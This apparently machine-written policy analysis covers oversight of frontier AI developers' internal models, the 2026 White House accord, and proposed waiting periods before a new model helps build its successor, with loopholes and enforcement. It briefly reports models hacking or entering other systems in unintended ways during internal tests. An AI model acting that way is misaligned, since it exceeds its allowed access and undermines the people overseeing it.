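The most useful legal disclosures for an outside evaluator are the published frameworks, which show what a company has promised to check. They don't name the strongest internal model or give its scores. A warning may be in a confidential summary, so the lack of a public one is weak evidence that a company has nothing to report.

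### Whether the White House Accord covers internal models

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, adds promises but no legal duties. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Trump called the accord morally binding. Duball describes the result as a continuation of self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

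*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks that the companies agreed to: controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor or evaluator to assess them, and an independent board committee to oversee all of this. The controls must monitor capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment".

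That wording covers at least some internal models, because a model in training is still internal. It is less clear whether "deployment" includes use by staff after training. The accord also asks companies to make sure that their models don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways, and it followed several incidents in which models did so during internal tests. Excluding internal use from a promise that responds to those incidents would make little sense, but a company could still argue for that narrow reading.

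The companies later agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a first board review by the same date. However, Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work, so hiring an auditor on time would not show that an audit had been completed.

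The auditors' reports go to the board committee, so the accord could give independent experts access to internal models without giving the public any new information. An outside evaluator should look for an audit report that names the models examined, gives the dates and lists any limits on the auditors' access.

### Making developers wait before they use a new model to build the next

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies must improve AI more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines five principles for American legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, which would fill much of the gap between quarterly summaries. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and embedded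 evaluators would get employee-like access. Amodei wants a federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states could exceed, according to passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

The proposal most directly relevant to internal models is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future models. A government agency could extend the period. The proposal aims to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build the next, and to prevent it from proceeding without human understanding.

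Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Parekh reports that the company has also delayed the first long training run of its next model by at least six weeks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate. He imagines that dangerous capabilities might be six generations away, in which case the 14-day waits would total only 12 weeks.

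On 2 December, Patel proposed an amendment under which no model could help build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) explains that the 90 days would start at public release, not at the end of training. Patel would let companies take time to build safeguards before release, and would allow the public version to refuse requests for advanced AI research. Companies could also keep models unreleased as long as they didn't use them for such research.

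The history of Mythos Preview shows how far apart the proposals are. The table treats 24 February 2026, when staff began using an early version, as the end of training, though the final version was probably finished later. For Patel's rule, it counts Fable 5 as the public release.

| Rule | The clock starts | Earliest use to build a successor |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14 days | 24 February | 10 March |
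| Amodei's 60 to 90 days | 24 February | 25 April to 25 May |
| Patel's 90 days in public | 9 June | 7 September |

Under Patel's rule, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to release a public version sooner, so September is an upper estimate in that respect. But the rule would need to specify how to count time when a model is off the market. Fable 5 was unavailable from 12 June to 1 July because of the government's order, and excluding those 19 days would have moved the date to 26 September.

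A wait also delays progress by less than its length, because the company can continue its research with older models. Suppose a new model would make research 20% faster than the model it replaces. During a 90-day wait, the company would lose the equivalent of 18 days of work at the old pace. The loss grows if each new model brings a larger speedup.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates the effect with a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60- to 90-day wait that began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout, would delay these by about two and four weeks respectively, and its pause in training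 would cause a delay of only two or three days. These estimates are very uncertain. Lifland supports the waiting period but would make it longer, and prefers direct limits on the computing that companies use for AI research.

#### Misuse

Amodei's version adds no risk of misuse, because it doesn't require a company to release anything. It also gives outsiders no new way to test the model unless they have access under his other principles.

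Patel's version would let the public see much more, but it would also pressure companies to release models that criminals might exploit. Patel replies that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to use for building its successor. That argument is stronger for misbehaviour by a model than for misuse by people, because a company can vet its own staff.

Safeguards like Fable 5's would make such a release less dangerous, but 90 days of public use would then reveal little about the new model's abilities in AI research, biology or hacking. It would be better at revealing strange or dishonest behaviour in ordinary work.

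#### Inference cost

A company could follow either rule even if its model were expensive to run. Under Amodei's rule, it could use its chips for customers, safety tests or older models while it waited. Under Patel's, it could sell the expensive model by the token, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5.

A company could meet Patel's requirement with a release that hardly anyone could use fully. It could offer the same weights but give outsiders a tenth of the tokens its staff have, which is roughly the ratio between a subscription and a research run in Parekh's comparison. Outsiders would then miss what the model can do on longer runs. Or the company could release a distilled model and argue that this met the requirement. In Patel's own example, the public release of Fable is enough to allow Anthropic to use Mythos internally. On a strict reading, however, Anthropic could never have used Mythos Preview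 to build a successor, because it never released that model.

To close these loopholes, the rule would have to require developers to offer the same weights that staff use, with the same maximum effort and token limits, at a price that covers the cost of serving. Perhaps few people would pay that price, but an evaluator with enough money could test the model properly.

#### Enforcement

Both rules depend on facts that only the developer can easily observe. Inspectors would have to decide when training ended, even if the company kept training the model while staff used it. They would also need a test for "significantly greater capabilities". Without one, a company could divide a large advance into many small updates and claim that none of them triggered the wait. Inspectors would also have to distinguish work on a future model's capabilities from related work, such as safety research or fixing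 the software that trains models.

Patel's version is easier to check in one respect, because everyone can see when a product goes on sale. But the public couldn't see whether staff had started using the model for AI research early, and would have trouble proving that the product had the same weights as the internal version. Embedded evaluators could compare the weights directly and search the records of internal use, provided that the company couldn't choose which records they saw.

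Neither rule would bind developers in other countries. Lifland thinks a slowdown would have to last years to make the risks very small. Because the United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks it would need an international agreement. Amodei opposes a pause but supports coordination with China alongside export controls on chips. A rule limited to American companies could still work for a few months per model, though each extension would use up more of the lead over China. Anthropic's 14-day experiment will provide some evidence about whether staff can follow such a rule, if the company lets its embedded evaluators check the records and publish what they find.
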